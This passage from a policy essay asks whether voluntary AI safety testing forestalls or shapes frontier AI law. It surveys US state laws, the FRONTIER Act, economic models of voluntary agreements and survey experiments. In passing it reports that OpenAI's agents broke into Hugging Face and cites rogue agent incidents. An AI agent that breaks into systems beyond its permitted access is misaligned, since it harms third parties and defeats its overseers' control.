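Lawmakers have already made some voluntary practices mandatory, but these mostly concern what developers publish. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. Developers also made a habit of issuing a report with each major model.

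California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made both practices compulsory for large frontier developers in September 2025. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks normal practice, but complained that not all of them reported enough. This is good evidence that the statute took its content from what developers were doing voluntarily. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that SB 53 then inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois.

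| Law | Voluntary practice it adopted | What it added | Does it require government testing before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Incident reports to the state, protection for whistleblowers, fines | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (signed 2025, in force January 2027) | Much the same as California | Incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office | No |
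| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Much the same as California | Third-party audits | No, the audits are by outside examiners |
| European Union, AI Act (2024) and code of practice (2025) | Developers' own testing for dangerous capabilities; safety frameworks, through the code | Legal duties to test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents, with fines | No, but the European Commission may evaluate a model itself |

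Illinois is the only one of the three states whose frontier law requires third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In September 2026, California passed two more laws that create a framework for independent evaluation and audits.

The European case fits the argument less well. Negotiators agreed the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, a month after Britain founded its testing institute and eight months before CAISI announced its first agreements, so voluntary government testing can hardly have prompted them. Voluntary practice had more influence on the code of practice, which explains how developers of the most capable models can meet the Act's general duties and calls for safety frameworks much like those they already had. Developers can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but the Act's duties still apply to them.

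None of these laws requires developers to give officials a model to test before release. The prediction that volunteering leads to mandatory rules has therefore come true for safety frameworks, but not yet for government testing. Bills in Congress would require pre-release review, but none has passed.

Even for frameworks, a practice that legislators can copy doesn't guarantee a law. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Utah could draw on the same voluntary practices as California, so federal opposition probably mattered more there than anything developers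 had done.

### What developers have asked for

OpenAI's position has changed a good deal. In August 2025 it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, urging him to harmonise state rules with national and global standards. In announcing the letter, OpenAI mentioned its recent commitment to testing with CAISI. This comes close to an open attempt to forestall stricter regulation, since the company presented voluntary federal testing alongside a request that California not diverge from wider standards. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month. Anthropic, by contrast, had endorsed the bill before it passed.

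By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for a national law. Its paper *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that would build on the state laws and make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. According to a summary quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the plan would make CAISI's evaluation of the most capable models mandatory. OpenAI already submits to CAISI's tests, so it would be asking Congress to require the same of its rivals.

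In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. Fortune (2026) noted that this broke with the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules, and cited an expert who thought preventing a catastrophe may be only part of OpenAI's intention.

The clearest request came on 9 September, when *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state laws until Congress acts. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reports that the company wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. OpenAI also backed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* also lists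 "pre-deployment evaluation gates" and notes that the European Union had just agreed to pare back similar rules.

OpenAI also asked that the law apply only to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and that governments not use it to restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House suspect the companies of seeking rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs.

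These limits weaken the critics' version of the argument, because the law would largely not cover smaller developers and open models. But it would still cover OpenAI's largest rivals. Meta, for example, had no agreement with CAISI in May, and a statutory duty to test would end whatever advantage it gets from not volunteering.

The timing also has a simpler explanation. OpenAI's call came two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and after several states had passed laws. A company that expects a rule whatever it does can still gain by helping to write it. On this reading, OpenAI had moved from trying to prevent regulation to trying to influence its terms, and its earlier volunteering may not have been a signal.

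### Federal preemption as the price

Federal preemption of state law is the most valuable thing Congress could offer developers in return for binding rules. OpenAI has argued that building the states' approaches into federal legislation would make it easier to establish a single national regime. A single regime is simpler to comply with, and if it also prevents states from going further, developers can accept a moderate mandate to forestall a stricter one.

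The main bill in this dispute is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors presented it as a uniform national standard that would avoid a "patchwork" of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out what developers would have to do.

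The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places more duties on larger developers. All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. Large ones would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed private examiner who could access their records at any time.

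An examiner who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day. This power to halt a model goes well beyond anything in CAISI's agreements. The summary doesn't list any duty to submit models for government testing. According to the summary, these orders would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would protect developers from improvised bans.

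Since June, the sponsors have twice reduced what developers would get in return. The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to DLA Piper, the draft defined development as anything a developer does before deployment. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO union federation and several advocacy groups objected to blocking state laws.

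In July the sponsors narrowed the bill so that it would preempt only new state obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. They still targeted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which cover these subjects. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the narrower bill, according to Capitol Releases.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a further revision that would make federal law a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that states could keep or pass more protective rules, and federal law would override only weaker ones.

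Suppose the federal law requires one audit a year and a state wants two. The July bill would stop the state from adding the second audit, but the November version would allow it. Developers would then have new federal duties without the single set of rules they were supposed to get in exchange. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

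An earlier vote suggests that voluntary testing was never enough to secure preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the federal government almost a year earlier. Senators had many reasons for their votes, and most AI rules have nothing to do with frontier testing. Still, a year later the leading House proposal offered preemption only together with binding duties.

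Whether Congress will pass the bill is uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, which strengthens Trahan's position, but Trump can still veto what they pass. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but expects divided government to complicate any law.

### Did volunteering weaken the laws it failed to prevent?

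Someone who thinks volunteering forestalls stricter rules could also cite this history as support. The state laws mostly require what the leading developers were already doing. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence for them, as Ziosi describes. Such a law adds little to those developers' costs, and many would gladly accept it to avoid licensing.

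Earlier proposals were stricter. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 53 contains none of these provisions. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law close to SB 53. Voluntary frameworks may have helped both governors by giving them a respectable milder option.

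Voluntary practices may also have made no difference to the weaker law that followed SB 1047. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whatever their use, and technology companies lobbied hard against it. Either could explain why the later law was weaker. Later additions also count against the idea that voluntary practices limit how strict the rules can become, since Illinois added audits and the FRONTIER Act would add a power to halt.

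The way bills change during drafting could help show whether volunteering weakens laws or brings them closer. In the first case, we would expect legislators to start with stronger duties and cut them back to what companies already do, citing existing practice as the reason. In the second, we would expect them to start from existing practice and add to it. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were weakened, as the first case predicts, but it is less clear that existing practice was the reason. Illinois's audits fit the second case.

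Comparing dangers would also help show whether volunteering brings rules closer or forestalls them. Government testers have given much more attention to hacking and weapons than to dangers such as AI systems that help to build their successors. Compulsory testing should come first for the dangers officials already test for if volunteering brings rules closer, and last for those dangers if it forestalls them.

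How companies respond to proposed rules also suggests why they volunteer. A developer that volunteers to bind its rivals would probably support a rule while it is still unlikely to pass. One that volunteers to forestall a rule would probably resist until the rule looks inevitable and then try to soften it. Anthropic's early support for SB 53 fits the first motive better, and OpenAI's change of position between 2025 and 2026 fits the second.

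The November revision could test developers' motives more directly. Developers who support a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in place probably do want their rivals bound, while those who support the FRONTIER Act only when it blocks those laws are probably using a moderate mandate to forestall harsher ones. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so developers have not yet had to choose.

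## The case that volunteering forestalls rules at the public's expense

Critics of voluntary testing can agree with developers that volunteering makes a stricter rule less likely, but object that the public gets too little in exchange. A voluntary scheme can burden developers less than a rule would while also protecting the public less.

Voluntary agreements between governments and polluters raised the same suspicion before AI did. Glachant (2004) notes in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* that many observers think these agreements achieve very little. One reason is that almost none of them legally bind the firm. Another is that firms would hardly volunteer for anything expensive. Glachant argues that the second reason doesn't hold for agreements made under threat of legislation, because a firm may accept quite a costly agreement to avoid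 a strict law. He takes the lack of legal force more seriously.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Most models of bargaining between a firm and a regulator assume that the firm keeps the agreement. Glachant (2007) drops this assumption in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, and his 2004 working paper shows how the bargain changes.

In the working paper, a regulator wants whatever is best for society, but only Congress can pass a law, and the firm can weaken that law by contributing to legislators' campaigns. The regulator may therefore prefer an agreement with the firm. If the firm breaks it, her only way to punish the firm is to ask Congress for the law she could have requested at the start. A firm that cares little about future costs can sign, do nothing, and face the law later than it would have without the agreement.

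A numerical example based on his model shows when this is a problem. Suppose each unit of protection is worth 1 to the public, and B units cost the firm B²/200, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Society does best with 100 units. If legislators care equally about public welfare and contributions, the firm lobbies the law down to 50 units. It then pays 12.5 to comply and 12.5 in contributions, or 25 in total.

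If courts could enforce an agreement, the firm would accept up to about 71 units to avoid that 25. The public would get more protection than the law would give, and the firm would save its lobbying money. Glachant proves that when firms always keep their promises, some agreement is always better than the law, although none reaches the level that is best for society.

Without enforcement, the firm keeps a promise only if keeping it costs less than the later law, discounted to today. In the table, a future cost of 100 counts as 72 today for a patient firm and 32 for an impatient one.

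| Weight legislators give to public welfare | Protection under the law | Most a patient firm will deliver | Most an impatient firm will deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 38 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 80% | 80 | 76 | 51 |

With these costs, a voluntary promise can outperform the law only if the firm gives future costs more weight than legislators give public welfare. This agrees with the published article, which finds that non-binding agreements can be better for society than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator heavily discounts the future. The table also shows that a weak Congress weakens voluntary schemes as well as laws. Firms deliver less in the top row than in the bottom one because the law they are trying to avoid is less of a threat.

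In another version of the model, the regulator doesn't know how patient the firm is. Every firm is then willing to sign any agreement, however demanding, because at worst the law arrives late. So a firm's signature is no evidence that it intends to keep the agreement.

AI developers are hard to place in the table. A company that expects the next two or three years to decide who leads the industry has little reason to worry about a law in year four, which suggests the impatient column. But technology companies have lobbied hard against strict AI bills, and if that lobbying is effective, the law they are avoiding may be weak too. The model's assumption that the regulator always notices a broken promise is also generous. American officials may notice one, but outsiders would struggle to, because the government publishes so little about its tests.

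### Acting early to weaken the threat

Developers can also weaken the government's bargaining position before negotiations start. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a firm that first takes some measures on its own and a regulator who then tries to negotiate an agreement. If the talks fail, the regulator can ask for a law, which is more likely to pass the harder she works for it.

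Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and that, on the same scale, the regulator needs 25 units of effort for a 50 per cent chance of getting it but only 9 for a 30 per cent chance. (In general, a chance of p takes 100p² units.) If the firm has done nothing, her best choice is the 50 per cent chance. If the firm has already taken measures worth 40, the law would add only 60, and her best choice drops to the 30 per cent chance.

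Early measures reduce the amount a firm will pay for an agreement. Suppose complying with the law would cost the firm 100 and its early measures cost 10. Those measures cut its expected cost if talks fail from 50 to 37, so it will now pay at most 37 for an agreement. Fleckinger and Glachant find that such measures leave society worse off if the regulator goes on to negotiate, but better off if she can only legislate, because the public keeps the early measures when the law fails to pass. In the example, when she can only legislate, they raise the public's expected gain after the regulator's costs from 25 to 49.

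Some AI developers published safety frameworks before signing testing agreements with the government, which is the order that worries Fleckinger and Glachant. Anthropic, for instance, published its framework almost a year before it signed its agreement. That doesn't show that the framework weakened the agreement, and nobody knows what the government would have asked for if there had been no framework.

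### Waiting for the firm to act

A firm that keeps its promises can still harm the public by making the government wait for it to do so. Egorov and Harstad (2017) find in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

The delay arises because a regulator and a firm each hope the other will act. The regulator would like the firm to regulate itself, which would save her the expense. The firm would most like to do nothing, but it prefers self-regulation to official regulation, which comes with red tape. If the regulator expected the firm to act soon, she would wait. But if the firm knew she would wait, it would never act. In the only stable outcome, each has some chance of acting at any moment, so neither can predict when the other will act.

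*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a working paper (Egorov and Harstad, 2015), gives formulas for these chances. Suppose regulation is worth 10 a year and costs the regulator 5 a year to run. Complying costs the firm 4 a year, red tape would cost it another 4, and both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year. The firm then regulates itself at a rate of 5 per cent a year and the regulator steps in at the same rate, so the public waits ten years on average for one or the other. If the firm had no way to regulate itself, the regulator would act at once.

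Citizens who want the regulation therefore get two thirds of the value that immediate regulation would have given them. The firm is better off, but the regulator gains nothing overall because the delay uses up everything she hoped to save.

If running the regulation costs 2 a year instead of 5, the average wait falls to four years, and the firm is four times as likely as the regulator to act first. The firm moves sooner because it has to act often enough to persuade the regulator to keep waiting. On this model, giving the government good testers and a cheap way to use them would lead firms to act voluntarily sooner, even if Congress never passed a mandate.

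Egorov and Harstad reach the opposite conclusion about who gains when no regulator is active. Firms then regulate themselves only to prevent or end a boycott, which helps the activists and hurts the firms. So the same voluntary measures can harm the public where the government was ready to act and benefit the public where it wasn't.

Their model favors volunteering by assuming that self-regulation is permanent and as protective as official regulation. A developer can withdraw from voluntary testing, and the tests may protect people less than a law would. But the model may underestimate the value of volunteering by assuming that an active regulator can impose a rule at any time. CAISI can't impose anything, and a bill in Congress can fail for reasons unrelated to what companies have done.

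### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

The White House commitments of 2023 allow a rough check on whether AI companies do what they volunteer to do. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the commitments to the Biden administration that July. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights from theft.

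The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, which makes the commitments sound like a temporary measure before a law. But they outlasted the binding rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, because President Trump revoked the order but left the commitments alone.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

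The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This gap is serious because a thief with the weights can run a model without its safeguards. The companies averaged only 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The best average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-made sound and images, is inflated because companies whose models make neither got the points automatically.

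Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic the point for sharing information with officials, because both had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The researchers found no public evidence that the other 14 companies had shared confidential information about risks with the government, although all had promised to share information.

These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep its other promises and still score zero on them. This matters most for weight security, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences. The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of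 child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether a company did anything because of its promise. All 16 companies report what their models can do, for example, but they would have a commercial reason to do that without any commitment.

The study therefore supports the complaint that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments or tell the public about them, but it doesn't show that companies broke half their promises. A legislator in 2024 would have had little evidence for deciding whether the commitments had made a law unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action by a company that has changed nothing. That illusion might forestall a law just as well as real action would. They propose better commitments, with precise terms and public progress reports, which governments could ask for without a statute.

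The scores stop at the end of 2024 and may be out of date. More recently, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including medical-device regulation and the EU's AI Act. Rost considers developers' voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six, and also the one in operation for the most capable models. This is one analyst's judgement of the designs, and he didn't check whether companies complied.

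Defenders of voluntary schemes argue that laws on AI go out of date quickly, but Congress could remove much of this problem by writing a general duty into law and letting an agency update the technical details. The 2023 White House commitments give the defenders some support. The July text covered models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. By September the White House had changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, and Congress would be very unlikely to amend a statute that quickly.

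Another defence is that an early mandate would entrench the leading companies. In the scores, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Meta, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten 41. If Congress had made the commitments compulsory as they stood, those ten would probably have had the most to change. But they include Apple, Nvidia and IBM, so the gap isn't simply between large companies and small ones. Some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't build models. A law could exempt such companies, as the FRONTIER Act does by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest developers.

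### What CAISI's tests change

The critics' case is weaker if government testing makes models safer, regardless of how it affects the chances of a law. In the United States, the testers have little money for this work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that CAISI had about $15 million for the year, its regular $10 million plus half of a two-year loan. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story that La Nación carried in November, puts CAISI's regular budget at about one eighth of its British counterpart's. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

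CAISI's findings have also become harder to see. In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out that month's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also had CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The tests under the order were final by August, but in November CAISI still wasn't publishing, though it has gone on testing models internally.

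Developers don't seem to have asked for CAISI to lose power. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI had talked to officials about the importance of preserving it. This is some evidence against the simple explanation that companies volunteer because they want weak testers, although a company may also prefer officials it knows to the security agencies that were taking over.

CAISI's independence is in doubt as well. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials will alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence.

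In Glachant's model, the regulator always bargains for the public, so any agreement she accepts is at least as good for the public as the law she expects. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, however, finds that agreements which reduce social welfare can't be ruled out. Glachant describes a later version of Hansen's model in which the firm negotiates with a politically biased regulator, while Congress would have passed a law in the public interest. If the regulator's interests are close to the firm's, both can gain from an agreement that keeps the matter away from Congress.

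CAISI seems to have had little influence on the government's own decisions about models. Transformer reports that it had only a minor role when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, but the president's advisers and cabinet members decided the matter among themselves. The government can delay a release without a licensing law, as it did with GPT-5.6, but a test result may not have been the reason for that delay.

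There is better evidence that testing leads to repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Companies also include UK AISI's findings in the documents they publish about new models. According to Transformer, the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

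These results are useful, but a company has its own reasons to fix a flaw that would let strangers take over its customers' computers. A legal power matters more when the repair would cost the developer more than it gains, for example by delaying a launch three months while a rival goes ahead. A voluntary scheme can fail in such cases even if it produces many cheap repairs.

Still, the British record somewhat weakens the critics' case. UK AISI has no more regulatory power than CAISI, yet Transformer describes it as having more influence across government, for instance through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre. This suggests that some of the problems with American testing come from a lack of money, staff and political support. Congress could provide the money and staff without making testing compulsory.

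### What the rule would have been

Defenders of voluntary testing can also reply that the real alternative is no oversight at all. Resources (2007) reported that most voluntary environmental programmes covered pollutants that governments had not yet regulated and might struggle to get legislative authority to regulate. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that governments can use voluntary agreements where other policies face strong political opposition. If the alternative for frontier AI is also no oversight, even weak testing leaves the public better off.

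How good the testing needs to be depends on how much it delays a law. Suppose voluntary testing gives the public v units of protection a year, and a mandate would give m. The mandate arrives after T0 years if companies don't volunteer and after T1 years if they do, and it then replaces the voluntary scheme. Volunteering leaves the public better off when

v × T1 > m × (T1 − T0)

If volunteering delays a law from year two to year five, the public gets five years of voluntary testing but loses three years of the law. The testing must then be at least 60 per cent as protective as the law to make up for the delay. If volunteering delays the law from year four to year five, the testing needs to be only 20 per cent as protective. If no law was coming, any protection from the testing is a gain.

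The testing must meet a higher standard if volunteering also weakens the law that eventually passes. Suppose the law that slips from year two to year five is also one fifth weaker. Measured over ten years, the testing would then have to be 80 per cent as protective as the original law to make up the difference.

Critics therefore have to show that a better law could have passed and that volunteering is why it didn't. They should also compare today's testing with a law as officials would enforce it. If Congress made testing compulsory but left CAISI with $10 million a year, the same small staff would run much the same tests, though it would also have access to models from companies that now stay out.

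Defenders of voluntary testing have to show that a good law was unlikely. This is harder now that three states have passed frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act is before the House, though Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. A critic and a defender could agree about everything CAISI does and still disagree about whether the public gains from it, because the critic expects a strong federal law in 2027 and the defender expects none before 2029.

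Both sides also need to know how much protection the tests give now. Officials could help answer that without a new law by letting CAISI publish its assessments again and by reporting what developers changed as a result.

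## Does voluntary action reduce the demand for regulation?

Researchers have tested whether voluntary action reduces support for a law by describing such action to people and asking whether they still want the law. The main experiments are about the environment and food, not AI, and their results differ on the size of the effect and even its direction.

### Experiments on six environmental rules

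For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz surveyed activists, the American public and government officials about six strict rules. Five would have banned bluefin tuna, genetically modified food, plastic food and drink containers, neonicotinoid insecticides (which may kill bees), and wind turbines in places where they endanger birds. The sixth would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

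For each rule, respondents first read a short case for and against it and gave their opinion. They then read about a voluntary programme and gave their opinion of the rule again. The researchers randomly varied the programme's breadth (whether all companies joined or half) and its depth (how much each member promised). In the car question, for example, manufacturers promised 50 miles per gallon in the deep version and 40 in the shallow one. Respondents then considered the same programme with the other level of participation and answered a third time.

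The table shows average support for the rules, on a scale from 0 to 100, before anyone mentioned a voluntary programme, and how many points that support changed afterwards.

| Group | People | Support before | All firms, deep | All firms, shallow | Half of firms, deep | Half of firms, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 2,374 | 69 | −20 | −14 | −3 | −2 |
| Petition signers | 1,722 | 76 | −18 | −11 | −1 | about 0 |
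| US public | 1,708 | 50 | −10 to −11 | −10 to −11 | −2 to −3 | −2 to −3 |
| Officials | 923 | 39 | −11 | −9 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

The Audubon affiliates were members, donors or email subscribers of a bird conservation society, and the petition signers had urged Congress to act on climate change. The officials' figures for half participation come from *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), which gives them separately for the first, second and third rule each official considered.

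A small promise from every company reduced support for a strict rule much more than a large promise from half of them. In the model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, firms offer citizens just enough to keep them from organising. Consistent with this, support fell most among petition signers, the people most likely to organise against these industries. But they still favoured the rules afterwards, at 58 out of 100 even when every company made a large promise. Support among the general public fell from an even split to about 40, which could affect a vote.

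The public also gave companies no more credit for a deep programme than for a shallow one. A company that only wanted to influence voters would therefore have little reason to promise more than the minimum. If voters react to AI in the same way, the secrecy of the August framework may not reduce its effect on them, because they would have paid little attention to its terms anyway. Depth did matter to activists, but mostly when every company took part.

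In 2016 Malhotra and colleagues surveyed another 608 officials and tested more levels of company participation. Support for the rules fell by about 3 points when half the companies joined, 1 point at 55 per cent, 5 at 75 per cent, 8 at 95 per cent and 13 when every company joined, so even a few holdouts seem to weaken the effect considerably.

These officials' answers are only a rough guide to how Congress would respond. About 9 per cent of those invited answered the first survey and 6 per cent the second, and at least three quarters of those who answered worked in local government. Only about 100 people in the first survey were federal officials or staff. The average official also already opposed the rules. If most of the change came from opponents becoming more opposed, it would change few votes.

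### How large is the effect?

People who answer the same question three times, with new information each time, may guess that the researchers expect their answers to change, and change them for that reason. Malhotra and colleagues checked for this in 2018 with about 4,000 Americans recruited online. Roughly half were asked about the insecticide rule and half about the tuna rule. Some gave an opinion before reading about a voluntary programme, and others gave one only afterwards. Reading about the programme reduced support for the rule by about the same amount in both groups.

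The order of the scenarios affected the results. Audubon affiliates who had just read about full participation did not lower their support for regulation when only half the companies took part. Those who read about half participation first lowered it by 6 points for a deep programme and 3 for a shallow one. In the most cautious comparison for officials, which uses only the first programme each person read about, support fell by 9 points when all companies joined and by 4 when half did.

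Partial participation may forestall rules somewhat more than the table suggests, because legislators can rarely compare it with the same scheme under full participation.

A later replication casts more doubt on the result. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) repeated the insecticide experiment with full industry participation and found no effect in the whole sample. Among participants who passed a test of whether they had taken in the information (a manipulation check), support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, and the drop was only marginally significant.

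The two teams asked nearly the same question, and it is unclear why their answers differed so much. Kim and colleagues worried that frequent news about corporate pledges might have already led people to assume companies were taking voluntary steps. If so, they would learn little from reading about one more programme. The effect of full participation on the public could then be between zero and about ten points, and it may be shrinking as pledges become more common.

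### When one company acts first

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found the opposite effect. In two studies published in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies, they examined whether public support for a law changes once companies have adopted the practice it would require, such as sustainable forestry or selling cage-free eggs. Company announcements could increase support for the law, though the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues describe the increase as moderate and strongest among conservatives.

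Two differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. One is that Malhotra and colleagues described a whole industry, or half of one, while the research behind Dana and Nadler's article was about individual companies. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, for example, asks whether McDonald's customers become more supportive of a ban on cages for hens once the company stops selling eggs from caged hens. If one company changes, most of the industry still hasn't, and a law would make the rest change too.

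The laws also differ in how far they go beyond what companies already do. A ban on selling bluefin tuna is much stricter than a promise to stop fishing in 40 per cent of the waters where the fish live, so the promise looks like a cheaper alternative to the ban. McDonald's already does what a law against cages would require, which suggests that the law is affordable. A conservative who distrusts regulators may also be reassured that a large business accepts it.

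Kim and colleagues also studied real companies in two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 participants in total. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's promises to reduce plastic waste, and everyone said whether they supported a law requiring shoppers to pay a deposit on bottles. Reading about the promises did not significantly change support for the law. It improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but it did not make the company better at persuading people for or against the law.

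The second experiment was designed so that opinion should be easy to change. Its subject was again insecticides, on which few people have fixed views, and it used real marketing material from Walmart and an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read the material than among people who hadn't. When the same people were compared before and after reading it, support rose by about 5 points.

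People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, and those who thought so supported regulation less. But the readers were also less likely to expect Walmart to oppose the rules, and people who didn't expect opposition supported regulation more. These effects largely cancelled out. One of the proposed rules was a complete ban, so the small rise in support also shows that a company's action can increase support even for a law that goes further than the company has.

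For AI, this suggests that the same voluntary testing could affect support for different rules differently. Mandatory pre-release review would require what several frontier developers already do, like the rules in Dana and Nadler's studies, so hearing about voluntary testing might increase support for it. Licensing goes much further, like the bans in Malhotra and colleagues' surveys, so hearing about voluntary testing might reduce support for it. This pattern would weaken the argument that volunteering forestalls regulation, because mandatory review is the closest substitute for voluntary testing.

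### Fewer inspections for volunteers

People can answer a survey without having to act on their answers, so evidence of what officials do is especially useful. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2008), Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam studied the 33/50 programme, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33 per cent and later by 50 per cent. They found that companies in the programme received fewer inspections.

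The agency did go easier on volunteers, but this was leniency in enforcing existing laws, which it could grant company by company. A legislature that declines to pass a law spares the whole industry, including companies that did not volunteer. If the volunteers really were polluting less, inspecting them less often may also have been a sensible use of inspectors' time.

CAISI can't reward developers in this way because it has no inspections to skip. California might be able to, if the officials who enforce its frontier law, SB 53, looked less closely at a developer that CAISI had tested. A developer could then gain from volunteering even if doing so didn't influence legislators.

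### Polls on AI testing

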